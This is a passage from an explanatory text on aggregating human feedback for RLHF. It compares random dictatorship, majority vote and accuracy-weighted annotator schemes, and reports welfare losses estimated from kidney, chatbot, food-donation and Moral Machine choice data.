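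Any such rule is strategyproof, since an annotator can't gain on any question by voting for the response she likes less. Exaggerating the strength of her preference has no effect because the rule uses only which response she prefers.

Majority vote on each question is one such rule. Another gives each response a probability equal to its share of the votes, which has the same effect as random dictatorship. The developer may give annotators different chances of being drawn but must fix these chances before seeing any reports. The developer doesn't need to store a separate model for each annotator. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that one model that chooses between responses at random can give everyone the same expected welfare as the lottery, exactly or as closely as the developer likes. Pooled RLHF approaches the same result when annotators make almost no mistakes, as explained in the section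 on misreporting.

The example population illustrates the harm of ignoring preference strength. The table compares four ways of answering questions about the population's three pairs of responses, assuming each pair is equally common.

| Method | Average utility | Difference from a coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Response with the higher average utility | 0.553 | +0.040 |
| Coin toss | 0.513 | 0 |
| Random dictatorship | 0.505 | −0.008 |
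| Majority vote on each question | 0.473 | −0.040 |

Random dictatorship does slightly worse than tossing a coin, because it favours group M on every question although group m has more at stake. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure welfare as the difference from a coin toss and prove that random dictatorship can lose any proportion of the best achievable welfare. Their proof uses a population in which one person's strong preference exactly cancels the weak, opposite preferences of everyone else, leaving only a tiny shared preference in the average. Random dictatorship decides almost every question by the larger, conflicting preferences, so it hardly serves the shared one.

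This is consistent with the earlier result that random dictatorship always achieves at least 1/k of the best average utility, because the two measures have different zero points. The earlier guarantee requires utilities that are never negative, but welfare relative to a coin toss can be negative, so losses can cancel gains. In the table, the same policy achieves 91% of the best average utility but a negative share of the best possible improvement over a coin toss.

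Majority voting on each question is neither a dictatorship nor random, but it can be strategyproof without contradicting the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem because the voting model restricts annotators' preferences. Both papers assume that utilities are weighted sums of features, but they allow different sets of preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider one prompt with many responses and give each response its own feature, so an annotator can rank the responses in any order. In the voting model, an outcome is a whole set of answers, and someone who prefers the first response to one question prefers it whatever the model answers to the others. This restriction gives annotators fewer ways to misreport their preferences, so more rules are strategyproof.

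This exception is of limited use for chatbots, because a prompt rarely has only two possible answers. If a developer must choose among answers A, B and C to one prompt, and people may rank them in any order, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies again. Splitting the choice into pairs doesn't help, because the pairwise votes still have to produce a single answer, and an annotator can vote against B to help C.

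To see how much random dictatorship loses in practice, Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated people's preferences from four sets of real choices. They then calculated the welfare lost relative to the best achievable, again measured from a coin toss:

| Choices | Welfare lost | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Which patient should receive a kidney | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Chatbot responses (Community Alignment) | 26.0% | 0.60 |
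| Where to send donated food | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Whom a vehicle should spare (Moral Machine) | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The margin is the difference between the two sides' vote shares, so a margin of 0.60 means a typical split of 80–20. Losses are smaller where majorities are larger. In the kidney and food datasets, people mostly agree on whether each feature counts for or against an option, but differ in how much weight they give it. None of the four populations resembles the worst case, in which strong and weak preferences cancel almost perfectly.

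A 26% loss on chatbot responses is still substantial. All the figures depend on estimated preferences. For the Moral Machine data, the fitted models predicted only 60% of new choices correctly, and their predicted probabilities were less accurate overall than a constant 50%. Estimates this noisy can make people look more different than they are, so the 41.8% may be too high. The food data come from only 19 people.

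### Rewarding accuracy and effort

Some proposals for honest feedback instead address annotators who may be careless or may not know the answer. One example is Hao and Duan's *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024). As Kleine Buening and colleagues describe it, annotators give feedback one after another, and the system combines their answers in a weighted average. It learns who is most accurate and adjusts the weights to give annotators an incentive to answer honestly. The method also assumes that annotators want to influence the estimated preferences rather than the final policy.

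Suppose annotators judge which of two responses gives the correct dose of a drug, and the developer multiplies an annotator's weight by 0.8 after every mistake. After 20 questions, someone with two mistakes has almost four times the weight of someone with eight. This gives annotators who want influence a reason to look up the dose. The scheme works because the developer can eventually find out which answer was right.

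Ordinary quality checks use the same idea. A developer can mix in test questions with known answers. If the pass mark is 16 out of 20, someone who clicks at random passes less than 1% of the time, while someone who is right 90% of the time passes about 96% of the time. The developer could also count feedback only from ordinary users who pass, although they have less reason than paid workers to take a test.

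Repeating questions is a way to check annotators without knowing the correct answers. In the kidney data that Wojtowicz and colleagues use, 23% of the comparisons repeated a question the person had already seen, and people changed their answer 6.9% of the time. This is roughly what we would expect if everyone picked the option they preferred 96% of the time. Repetition measures how consistently people answer, so it can identify someone who is rushing, but not a strategic annotator whose false answers are consistent.

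Reweighting by accuracy becomes harmful when people disagree because they want different things. No fact shows whether A or C is the better answer for the example population, so the developer might measure agreement with the majority instead. At β = 10, members of group m almost never agree with the majority about A and C. After 20 such questions, a typical member of group m would keep about 1% of her original weight, and a typical member of group M more than 90%. Members of group m could keep their influence only by answering as group M does, so the scheme would reward them for misreporting.
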